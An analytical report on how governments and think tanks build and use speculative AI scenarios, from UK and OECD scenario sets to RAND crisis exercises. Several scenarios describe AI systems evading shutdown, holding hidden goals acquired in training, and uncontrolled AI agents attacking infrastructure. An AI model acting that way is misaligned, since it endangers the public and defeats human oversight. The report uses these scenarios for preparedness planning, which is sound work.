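# Speculative AI scenarios in policy planning: does grounding in current research make them informative?

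## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A scenario is a structured account of one way the future could unfold, written to explore or test something, not necessarily to predict. Governments, defence ministries and research groups write scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) to test policies and rehearse crises. Many are speculative, meaning they include capabilities or events that have not yet occurred, so there is no record of how often these happen.

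A forecast estimates how likely an outcome is, while a scenario describes how events could unfold. For example, a forecaster might say there is a 20% chance that AI systems will do most remote work by 2030. "Transformation Economy", one of five scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), instead describes for policymakers what could follow from such a change. From 2029 onwards, AI can automate most of what a remote worker does, and most firms use it that way. Unemployment rises to recession levels. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, many at lower pay, and most of the profit goes abroad. Income tax receipts fall just as welfare spending rises. *AI Scenarios 2030* gives no probability for any of these events and treats estimates of likelihood as outside its scope.

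### Scoring a forecast

A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a certain date, so that someone can score it afterwards. The analyst's 20% doesn't fully meet this definition, because "most remote work" could mean most tasks, most hours or most jobs. Once someone chooses a meaning, the forecast can be scored. A common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The analyst's penalty is 0.04 if AI systems are not doing most remote work by 2030, and 0.64 if they are. One penalty is little evidence of the analyst's skill, since events with a 20% chance ought to happen one time in five. Over a few hundred forecasts, the average begins to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

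The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how detailed a forecast's wording may need to be. The institute asked a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong forecasting record) about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If the panel does agree by then, the median expert expects the agreement to come in 2050.

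Another of the institute's questions, with a much nearer date, concerned the "time horizon" measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. A system's time horizon is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person needs, that it completes at a given success rate. In April 2026 the best system had a time horizon of 1.5 hours on software tasks at 80% success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That forecast already looked low on May 8, before the survey closed, when METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model.

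Unlike a forecast, "Transformation Economy" does not claim that its story will come true, so full employment in 2030 would not prove it wrong.

### Plausible and probable

Scenario writers claim that their futures are plausible, meaning that each could happen given current knowledge. Plausibility isn't expressed as a number, so several futures can all be plausible even if they exclude one another, whereas their probabilities cannot total more than 100%. For example, the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) judges that AI progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate over the period. Those judgements are consistent, but an analyst could not give each of the four outcomes a 50% chance, because the total would be 200%.

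Adding detail widens the difference between a scenario and a forecast. A detailed story is often easier to believe than a vague one, but every added event is one more thing that has to happen as written. If each of five steps has an 80% chance, given the steps before it, the whole story has about a 33% chance. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is an example. It describes, period by period up to 2030, a race between American and Chinese developers to build superhuman AI, and the story required choosing a particular set of goals for the AI. Eli Lifland, a co-author, told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he thought the team had given the goals they chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

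Lifland also described the opposite mistake, which is to write a scenario using only the likeliest outcome for each month. If each month carries a 3% chance of some extraordinary event, the scenario will never include one. But over two years, the chance of at least one is about 52%, assuming the months are independent. The scenario will therefore be less eventful than its author should expect those two years to be.

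The Government Office for Science justifies leaving probabilities out of scenarios by appealing to deep uncertainty, a situation in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. It holds that neither more data nor more calculation can settle such a matter. Many forecasters would disagree, and some economists have in effect done so by assigning probabilities to scenarios. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they gave a 47% chance that a "moderate progress" scenario would best match the world of 2030, and a 14% chance that an exceptionally rapid one would.

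It is hard to assign a probability to a whole scenario, though, because no real year will match it exactly and somebody has to judge which scenario came closest. On the institute's expert panel, the experts estimated on average that 23% of panellists would pick "rapid progress" as the best match for 2030, and the institute reported this as the probability of rapid progress. It changed the wording after a critic objected, according to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a post about the panel. The two readings are very different, because someone who is certain that 23 panellists in 100 will choose "rapid" is also certain that most of the panel will not.

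### How a story that never happens can be useful

Suppose an official in a finance ministry reads "Transformation Economy" and asks how the government would pay for unemployment benefits if income tax receipts fell in the same years that claims rose. If none of the ministry's plans contains an answer, the official has found a gap in them. That finding would hold even if AI progress stalled in 2027, because a deep but ordinary recession would expose the same gap. The Government Office for Science intends this kind of use, and asks each policy team to work out what a given world would mean for its own area.

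An official can imagine more disasters than any budget could cover. Judging how plausible each scenario is helps the official choose which ones are worth an afternoon's work, but not how much money to set aside for each.

### What will happen, what can happen, how to get there

Some scenario authors are more willing to predict than the Government Office for Science. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user needs to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, and their authors expect events to resemble them. Exploratory scenarios address what can happen. Normative scenarios start from a target and describe how to reach it.

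Researchers disagree about whether predictions count as scenarios. Börjeson and colleagues include them because many practitioners do, but note that early developers of the method, such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, would not have. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, follow the older usage and describe scenario writing as aiming for plausibility rather than prediction. They had news readers, content creators and technology developers write short stories about generative AI and the news. Scenario techniques also vary, and Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, found 23 variations in the literature.

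*AI Scenarios 2030* is exploratory. Its five stories range from a slowdown in AI progress to a runaway acceleration, and are meant to test the limits of existing policy. Most crisis exercises are also exploratory. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of "Robot Insurgency", an exercise by the American research organisation RAND. Players act as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to a crisis; the designers fix the crisis but leave the response open.

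*AI 2027* is predictive. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their best guess and name predictive accuracy as their goal. They later added a note because the title can mislead readers. When they published, 2027 was their modal (single likeliest) year for AGI. Their median years, by which they thought AGI as likely as not to exist, were somewhat later because their forecasts had a long tail of later years. Their confidence also falls as the story proceeds. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes April 2027 on its *About Us* page as the last point in the plot that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. A critic can therefore fairly hold the early chapters to a higher standard of accuracy than the ending.

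The same group, the AI Futures Project, then wrote a normative scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and humanity holds off superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) until 2040. The group recommends this course but does not expect it. However, it says that the effects it depicts once governments adopt the plan are predictions. The document therefore contains both recommendations and predictions, and a reader who wants to dispute a claim has to work out which kind it is.

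Readers who misunderstand what a scenario is for can dismiss a useful one. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of population and resources, extended trends forward to show where the world was heading if nothing profound changed. In *The field of scenarios*, Goeminne and Mutombo blame much of the distrust that followed on a misunderstanding of the purpose of such information. They think the study mattered mainly because it started a debate.

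### Where the method came from

Ramirez, Bhatti and Tapinose (2019), in *Exploring How Experience and Learning Curves Decrease the Time Invested in Scenario Planning Interventions*, follow the usual account in tracing scenario planning to the military and RAND in the United States and to national planning in France. Kahn worked at RAND for the US military in the 1950s (WikiEducator, *A brief history*). He mainly studied nuclear war between two armed powers. No such war had ever happened, so there was no record from which to estimate the odds. Kahn described how one might begin and proceed so that planners could think about their choices beforehand.

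In France at about the same time, Gaston Berger developed a method he called *La Prospective*, which was intended to guide public policy. The encyclopedia article *Scenario planning* describes its scenarios as normative, meaning that they set out a future for the state to work toward.

Pierre Wack developed scenario planning at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s to help managers see their own business differently, which he called the "gentle art of reperceiving" (quoted on the Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* page). One company's success is weak evidence that the method works. Shell might have done well in that decade's oil crisis without it, although enthusiasts often give it the credit. But the idea of using scenarios to learn has lasted. Ramirez and colleagues describe a now popular approach, "intuitive logic", whose users look back at the present from a small set of contrasting futures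 instead of making projections from quantitative data.

### Three ways to inform

People who write AI scenarios today have inherited all of these aims. A scenario may inform readers by predicting what is coming. It may expose a gap in a plan, as in the finance ministry case. Or it may change what readers notice. A minister who has spent a day working through an imagined 2030 might catch a warning sign the following month that a colleague misses.

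A scenario might predict events, expose a gap in a plan, or help readers notice trouble, and each of these claims needs its own evidence. Judging a prediction means comparing the story with events, and preferably also with what a simple extrapolation would have given. An analyst can test for a gap in a plan without waiting for later events, by checking that the story's conditions are possible and seeing whether the plan fails under them. Testing whether a scenario helps people notice trouble requires a study of people, ideally comparing readers of the scenario with similar people who never read it. Such evidence is harder to collect than it may seem. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) draws on more than 30 sessions of a game about AI's future and reports that most players were interested in playing again. That measures satisfaction, but doesn't show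 whether the players became better at spotting trouble.

Authors often hope for several of these benefits at once. Kokotajlo and colleagues want to be accurate, and they also say that writing out the whole picture made them notice questions they had not considered. Writing the scenario could have helped them in this way even if their predictions about 2027 turn out to be badly wrong.

Grounding a scenario means tying its starting facts, rates of change and causal steps to published evidence. Whether this makes a speculative AI scenario informative may well depend on how the scenario is used. Measured rates of progress should improve a prediction, at least over its first few steps. They matter less to a finance ministry examining what would happen to its budget if AI took over most remote work. The ministry needs enough research to believe this could happen, but further studies would not change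 the size of the shortfall. Good sourcing could also affect how readers respond. A sceptical minister might take an unfamiliar danger more seriously, but might also come to believe that the world will follow the one path the scenario vividly describes.

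## How do governments build AI scenarios?

A government could write thousands of AI scenarios, but its officials will have time to consider perhaps five. Most of the method is narrowing these down, and each cut determines which futures officials can later test policies against. The UK set out its method in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) and adapted it for *AI Scenarios 2030*, the June 2026 set that contains "Transformation Economy".

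### From 27 unknowns to five stories

The office wrote the first set quickly in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted that November. The document is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government departments contributed through workshops and reviews. The office also commissioned a small study of public reactions, in which participants ranked safety above capability and found the risks easier to picture than the benefits.

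The Government Office for Science began with a list of 27 unknowns, such as whether AI systems will be able to improve themselves and how much global conflict there will be. It grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", meaning factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose future value is unknown. The five were how capable AI is, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and the geopolitical context.

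For each of the five factors, the office wrote two extreme outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI responds to requests under human oversight and cannot improve itself. At the high end, an early form of AGI acts without human input, even in the physical world, and can set its own goals. The office admits that limiting each factor to two extremes is unrealistic, but it needed the simplification to keep the number of combinations manageable, at 32.

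The office then shortened the list by morphological analysis, which means listing every combination of outcomes for the uncertain factors and removing the contradictory ones. Analysts compare outcomes two at a time rather than imagining each combination in full. If two outcomes cannot sensibly occur together, they remove every combination containing both. Five factors with two outcomes each produce 32 combinations and 40 pairs to check, and ruling out a single pair removes 8 of the combinations.

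For example, an analyst could use a small table to combine three factors: AI's capability, its adoption by firms and the number of jobs lost to it.

| Capability | Adoption | Job losses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Keep |
| Low | Low | High | Strike out |
| Low | High | Low | Keep |
| Low | High | High | Keep |
| High | Low | Low | Keep |
| High | Low | High | Strike out |
| High | High | Low | Keep |
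| High | High | High | Keep |

Low adoption contradicts high job losses, because AI cannot replace large numbers of workers at firms that barely use it. Ruling out this pair eliminates two of the eight combinations, regardless of AI's capability. The Government Office for Science used the same reasoning when it revised its scenarios. It raised the adoption score for the forerunner of "Transformation Economy" from middling to the maximum, because so many firms would have to adopt AI before job losses became widespread.

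Even this contradiction is partly a matter of judgement. The office also notes that uneven adoption could cause significant job losses. This might happen if a few very large employers automated and everyone else waited. An analyst with that case in mind would keep the two rows.

In 2023 the office's own checks cut the 32 combinations to 13. Its methodology chapter does not list the 19 rejected combinations or give the reasons, so an outsider cannot tell how many were contradictory and how many the analysts just found implausible. Experts then voted on the 13 to help find five that were diverse and interesting. Likelihood was not a criterion, so they could have passed over a future that most of them expected in favor of a more instructive one. The office restored the detail that the two-way choices had removed and wrote full stories only after the vote.

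### The five worlds of 2026

The office worked on the 2026 set with the science and technology department and the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. Thirteen government bodies joined the workshops, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence. Sixteen outside experts, including Shane Legg of the AI developer Google DeepMind, reviewed the scenarios or advised on them.

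The office rewrote the evidence behind the critical uncertainties but broadly kept the uncertainties themselves. The main change was to separate job losses from adoption, since how widely firms use AI is a different question from how it affects employment. The office now scores each of the resulting six factors from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 profiles. However, four of the five published scenarios are reworked from the first set, so the 2023 vote still influences what officials read.

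| World | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Whether a high score is good depends on what is being scored. A 5 for security means that AI stays under control, while a 5 for displacement means that it replaces large numbers of workers. Even a 1 for capability describes systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026. The scores are also rough. Slow Burn has a 3 for access in its own story but a 2 in an annex, which suggests reading the scores as shorthand for the stories rather than as measurements.

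The office sorts the worlds into three trajectories according to how fast AI improves. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028, and by 2030 AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. The two worlds differ mainly in who has the technology. In Slow Burn, firms restrict what AI may do on its own, many voters oppose the technology, and it spreads about as gradually as electricity did in the early twentieth century. In Open Frontier, anyone can download "open-weight" models nearly as good as the best private ones. Businesses and criminals both benefit from cheap AI, and operators occasionally lose control of systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown.

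Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy share the middle trajectory, in which AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. Their capability sections are almost word for word the same, yet Augmented Growth has stable unemployment and rising wages, while Transformation Economy has unemployment at recession levels. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and most firms use AI to produce more with their existing staff. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate the jobs. A finance ministry can learn from this pair that AI's ability does not by itself determine how many people lose their jobs, but not which other factor makes the difference, because access and international cooperation also differ between the scenarios.

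Take-Off is the only scenario on the third trajectory. AI takes over AI research, improves rapidly, and from 2029 outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The leading system has acquired hidden goals during training and now controls critical systems. Its developers are racing against China and dismiss the warnings. The economy grows as it did in the boom after the Second World War, but unemployment rises above recession levels. The office says its higher-capability scenarios rest on assumptions and expert judgement as well as measured trends.

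### Three design choices and their costs

None of the five scenarios includes a response from the UK government. The office left it out so that officials can add a policy and see what changes, which would be difficult if the story already contained one. This makes the scenarios less realistic. In Transformation Economy, ministers do nothing as unemployment climbs, though the office itself wrote in the first set of scenarios that such inaction was implausible.

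Leaving out policy also makes the scenarios more pessimistic. In 2023 the office excluded any largely benign scenario because most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action. It added Augmented Growth in 2026, partly for balance. Because the office chose scenarios this way, the number that end badly is not evidence that AI will probably turn out badly.

The office has not fully kept to that rule. In Augmented Growth, safety standards exist because allies agreed on them, including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs. Britain could hardly join such an agreement without a policy of its own. An official who wanted to use the scenario to test whether the UK should press for common standards would find them already in place.

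The second choice, leaving out likelihoods, doesn't help an official with one free week decide whether to spend it on Slow Burn or Take-Off. The office's key findings still reveal some of its opinions about likelihood. It expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, but in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete at that level. A reader can infer that the office considers Open Frontier less likely than some of the other scenarios, but not how much less likely.

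Other organisations assign probabilities to their scenarios. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the age of AI* offers three projections of AI progress over 36 months, and as of August 2026 it gave the one called "Plateau" a 5% probability. That figure could be badly wrong, but a planner can at least dispute it, and can see from it that the institute would not put half its effort into preparing for a plateau.

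The office also generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely adopted, because reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. In the table of scores, the two worlds with the weakest AI score 1 and 3 for adoption, and the other three score 4 or 5. None of the worlds has very capable AI that most firms don't use, although that combination is not contradictory and remained in the three-factor example above.

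The most serious gap in the set seems to be the lack of a scenario in which AI is capable but adoption is slow. The Government Office for Science lists this among the limitations and says that restricted access, law or organisational habits could hold adoption down. Its own evidence shows how far adoption can lag behind capability. In 2026 only about one firm in four used AI, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did. A department designing a retraining scheme for the mass job losses of Transformation Economy also needs to know what happens to the scheme if AI could do the jobs but employers hold back for years and then all adopt it at once, which none of the five scenarios covers.

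### Everyday life in Canada

A government can also write scenarios without combining factors. *Foresight on AI*, published in February 2026 by Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight organisation, has four scenarios and no axes or scores. Policy Horizons staff reviewed the literature, consulted government analysts and decision makers, and held long conversations with AI experts. They turned 20 insights from an earlier report into comics, letters and short stories, some dated 2035.

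In one comic, a woman with good credit and a good job cannot find a flat. Her landlord's AI recorded a man entering her home at midnight and lowered her score, and it shares tenants' data with other landlords. The man is her brother, who looks after her son when she works nights. She never learns why 22 applications failed. A housing official could use the comic to ask a specific question: does any current rule require a landlord to tell her why? The British worlds, written for every department at once, seldom describe a single decision about a single person.

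Policy Horizons Canada's four scenarios cover AI in public places, AI companions, unreliable AI in institutions, and changes at work. Each is followed by possible consequences for policy, such as privacy becoming a luxury people pay for by subscription. But AI is already everywhere in all four, and none covers a halt in AI progress, runaway progress, or rivalry between the United States and China. A department could use the set to look for gaps in consumer protection, but it would need something else to plan for a sudden change in what AI can do.

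### Capability alone: the OECD

The OECD took nearly the opposite approach in February 2026. Its four scenarios describe only what AI can do if progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The working paper scores AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity, memory and control of robots, with 5 meaning roughly human level. It barely covers who owns the systems, who loses a job or which countries cooperate.

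The OECD interviewed nine technical experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and a larger expert group reviewed the drafts. The experts' expectations for 2030 fell within the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, although all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The OECD assigned no probabilities, but it printed the evidence for and against each scenario side by side, which makes its reasoning easier to challenge than a story alone would be.

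The narrow scope of the OECD scenarios leaves room for detail. In one variant, "Forgetful AI", systems become creative and good at checking their own reasoning but cannot reliably remember what they learn on the job. The British scenarios can't show this mix of strengths and weaknesses because each world has a single capability score. The OECD set also allows for less progress. Its "Progress Stalls" scenario leaves AI at about its late 2025 level, whereas even Slow Burn, the British scenario with the least progress, assumes substantial improvement after mid-2026.

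The OECD supplemented expert opinion by extrapolating time horizons, which for software work had been doubling every seven months. Its "Progress Accelerates" scenario assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. From October 2025 to mid-2030, a constant seven-month doubling time would give about eight doublings. The accelerating rate gives about sixteen, which makes the final time horizon more than 200 times longer. The scenario therefore depends heavily on the 10% assumption, which a reader could easily overlook.

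### A think tank that shows its reasons

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used the same technique as the British office and explained its method in more detail. Its report, *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or many compete.

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine, framed as yes-or-no questions such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The staff worked through pairs and triplets of answers, and gave reasons for ruling out some of the combinations.

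One elimination follows almost entirely from logic. If the best American developer leads the best Chinese one by less than a year, no company can be a year ahead of all its competitors, at least while those two countries have the leading companies. Another elimination depends on the centre's forecast that governments will not treat AI as a top security priority until it can automate AI research. The centre therefore ruled out an arms race between the United States and China before that point. But governments may well race because of what they expect AI to do later, so a reader could reasonably put those combinations back.

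The centre removed another group of combinations to keep the set small. It thought that powerful open-weight models might exist without large-scale misuse, but left that combination out because misuse matters more to policymakers. Without this explanation, a minister might have concluded from the scenarios that open models lead to disaster. The British office may have made similar choices among its 19 rejected combinations, but its readers cannot tell.

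The centre also dropped job losses as a separate factor, reasoning that they largely follow from how independently AI can work. The British office instead gave job displacement its own axis. That choice seems right, at least for a labour ministry, because equally capable AI leads to very different levels of unemployment in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy.

Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the centre's drafts between 2024 and April 2025. The centre excluded people who worked directly for AI companies, to protect its independence from commercial interests, and so lost some knowledge of what those companies were building. It decided against assigning likelihoods to the scenarios. It added graphs in which the computing power behind the largest AI model grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5 in the fastest, before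 the growth tapers off. The graphs aren't evidence for the scenarios, because the centre chose the growth rates to fit them.

Many of the same people worked on these sets. Hamish Hobbs drafted the OECD paper, advised on the British set of 2026 and contributed to the think tank's scenarios. The think tank took its upper limits for computing power partly from *AI 2027*, and its experts included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote that project. The British office cites the OECD paper. So when several sets include a sudden acceleration in AI, their agreement is weaker evidence for that possibility than if the groups had worked independently.

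### Who has used the scenarios?

The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its first set of AI scenarios and that there is regular demand for them. It describes only one case in detail, based on an account from officials at the Department of Health and Social Care. The officials adapted the scenarios to test current health and care strategies, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from the AI industry to check whether the results were credible.

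The department kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It treated highly capable AI as a given, because it thought the real question for the health service was how to deploy and govern such systems. The department thereby made a judgement about likelihood that the scenarios' authors had declined to make. That judgement may be correct, but without Slow Burn the exercise could not show what happens to a hospital plan that counts on AI saving staff time if the savings turn out to be small.

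The published account, which appears in the office's own report, describes the process but doesn't name any policy that changed as a result. Global Government Forum's July 2026 news article, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, lists the steps the office recommends to departments but doesn't name any department that has followed them. For now, the evidence that the British scenarios have influenced policy is the office's own statement.

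The evidence for the other sets is no stronger. The OECD states in *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* that its scenarios contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is again a statement by the scenarios' own author, and it concerns a scientific report, not a government decision. Bengio, who chaired the safety report, was also one of the nine experts the OECD had interviewed.

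Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted a workshop on AI scenarios with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Cass-Beggs and da Mota summarise the workshop in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

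## How do defence and security planners use imagined futures?

The Canadian workshop on AI scenarios took place in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. They considered five possible versions of 2030, three of which included superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota acknowledge that experts disagree about where AI is heading, but they think that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for a government to have no plans, because so much would be at stake.

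Defence planners often prepare for imagined crises without agreeing on how likely they are, and simple arithmetic shows why this can work. Suppose a response plan costs $1 million to write and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the crisis came. The plan is worth writing if the chance of the crisis is above 0.1%, so an official who puts the chance at 1% and a colleague who puts it at 30% should both want it. They only need to settle their disagreement when the preparations are expensive. A $100 million programme that would prevent the same damage breaks even at 10%, so the colleague should support it and the official should not.

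Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, give a historical reason to plan before everyone agrees. The attacks of September 11 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hopes of a stable relationship with Moscow. In both cases, they argue, policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but had not planned for the hardest form those trends might take. However, they chose these examples with hindsight. Planners also prepare for crises that never come, and a fair test of contingency planning would have to count the resources spent on those too.

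Officials need details to rehearse a response to an AI emergency, and a scenario supplies them. It specifies what has happened, what the government knows and how long it has, so that officials must name the agency that would act and the law that would allow it to. RAND, where Kahn had once imagined nuclear wars, has a format for this called "The Day After". Its researchers used the format to study nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how they then used it to take senior security officials and telecommunications executives through an imaginary information-warfare crisis.

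### Choosing extreme cases on purpose

Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the Ottawa scenarios from three unknowns: how fast AI's capabilities grow (five possibilities), whether people can control the systems (two) and how many developers are at the frontier (three). They kept five of the 30 possible combinations. The British experts had voted for a diverse and interesting set, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota leaned towards extreme futures, which they considered harder to deal with and neglected by governments.

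In the mildest scenario, "AI Stall", AI in 2030 is only slightly more capable than in 2026. In "Precarious Precipice", AI outperforms people at many computer tasks, and one more breakthrough could produce AGI. In the other three, superintelligence is controlled by several rivals, by a single owner, or by nobody. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence by 2030, but they included two scenarios that assume such control because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. This is a good use of improbable scenarios, because an official can accept that superintelligence will be controllable and still see a danger. In "Hyperpower", for example, the owner of the only superintelligence could dominate everyone else.

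The choice of scenarios also limits what the workshop could establish. Its main finding is that governments must prepare for the full range of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The organisers picked scenarios that highlight neglected dangers and sent participants a background paper describing them beforehand, so a day of discussion was quite likely to reach that conclusion. They also ran the workshop under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids revealing who said what, so readers can't tell which views came from intelligence officials and which from AI researchers. Others have since cited the finding with more confidence than this warrants. The Canadian research network RAS-NSA published a piece in a debate on security policy that presents it as the conclusion of an exercise for officials, although Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that not every participant necessarily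 shares the views in their report.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their recommendations into "no regrets" actions, which would help in most of the scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. The first group includes monitoring AI incidents and keeping offline copies of essential knowledge, and the second includes building the ability to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Planners usually carry out the no-regrets actions and only keep the bets ready, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments may need to start on both at once. They describe the cost as relatively modest but give no estimate. Preventing superintelligence everywhere would need inspections and the consent of rival powers, so an official who puts the risk at 1% has good reason to ask for a figure before agreeing.

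### Two hours as the National Security Council

RAND's Day After exercises on AGI are meant to give officials practice in handling crises. Smith and colleagues think AGI's effects are so large and uncertain that the United States is unlikely to deal with them mainly through laws and policies made in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises instead. Rich Girven, writing for the RAND team around the time of its first report in October 2025, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

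A session lasts two hours and the players need no preparation. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee, the group of cabinet-level officials on the National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Someone playing the Treasury secretary argues for the Treasury's interests but doesn't have to imitate any real secretary. An expert briefs the group on the crisis, the players ask questions and debate their options, and then the crisis changes, usually for the worse. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their decisions from the first hour. In some sessions they also work backwards to identify what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

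The game's designers set the action 12 to 18 months ahead and keep politics, technology and known security weaknesses much as they are now, so players can't rely on an agency or a law that doesn't yet exist.

In turn one of Robot Insurgency, an unknown attacker has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that run water and power supplies. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world. In turn two, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

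All four groups tried to work out who was responsible, because their response to China depended on it. If China had launched the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's immediate help to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so the players asked for a faster way to trace AI attacks. They also looked for steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

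In turn two, the players learned the attacker's identity, which they had most wanted to know, but they still struggled to find a response. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once AI agents had spread so far. They wanted to counterattack but didn't know how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down the rest, but they didn't know which machines were most at risk, how to coordinate with the many companies that make and run them, or whether an off switch would work on a machine the agents already controlled. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks it would need to organise any response.

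All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance, for talking about rogue AI. The two groups that discussed the public's role at length did not settle it. Some players wanted to enlist civilians, perhaps even to destroy dangerous robots, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

### Gaps that anyone can check

An exercise like this is best at revealing possible gaps in preparation, such as the lack of a list of infrastructure to unplug. The players wanted one but had to use the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which names whole industries rather than the particular pumping stations to disconnect first. Anyone with access to government can check whether a more detailed list exists. If it doesn't, that would matter even if the story never came true, as with the finance ministry's missing budget plan. The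 same is true of a missing response plan or a missing legal power to order a shutdown.

The exercises are better at finding gaps than at showing that existing arrangements are good enough. RAND's notetakers looked for capabilities and playbooks (prepared plans of action) that the players needed, and they recorded needs that the discussion only implied as well as those that players stated. Some of the reported needs are therefore partly the analysts' inference. The fact that players want a capability, such as a weapon against a rogue AI, is also not evidence that it could be built or would work.

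The exercises provide no evidence of how likely an attack by rogue AI agents is, however many times they are run, because the designers wrote the agents into the script. The story was set in late 2025 and early 2026, and no such attack occurred, but Girven says the exercises are for preparedness rather than prediction.

It is also hard to infer from the four runs how real officials would behave. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of them made up the whole fourth group. The other three groups had only 6 officials among their 39 players, and most of the rest were policy analysts. The players, including former cabinet-level officials, had only two hours, and no lives depended on their advice. The scenario also changed slightly between runs, so a difference between two groups might come from those changes.

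Experimental games could give better evidence about behaviour, and the European Leadership Network wants governments to fund more of them. The designers would change one thing, such as whether an intelligence report blames China, and compare the decisions of groups that saw different versions. RAND may move some way towards this, as Smith and colleagues suggest letting players in future runs trace the attack quickly, which would help to show how much difference fast tracing makes.

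### Two races and a virus

Robot Insurgency players changed their advice according to the facts they were given, but in another RAND scenario, players with the same facts gave opposite advice. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of this second scenario, a crisis in which nobody attacks anyone. American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it regards as AGI, and asks for government support.

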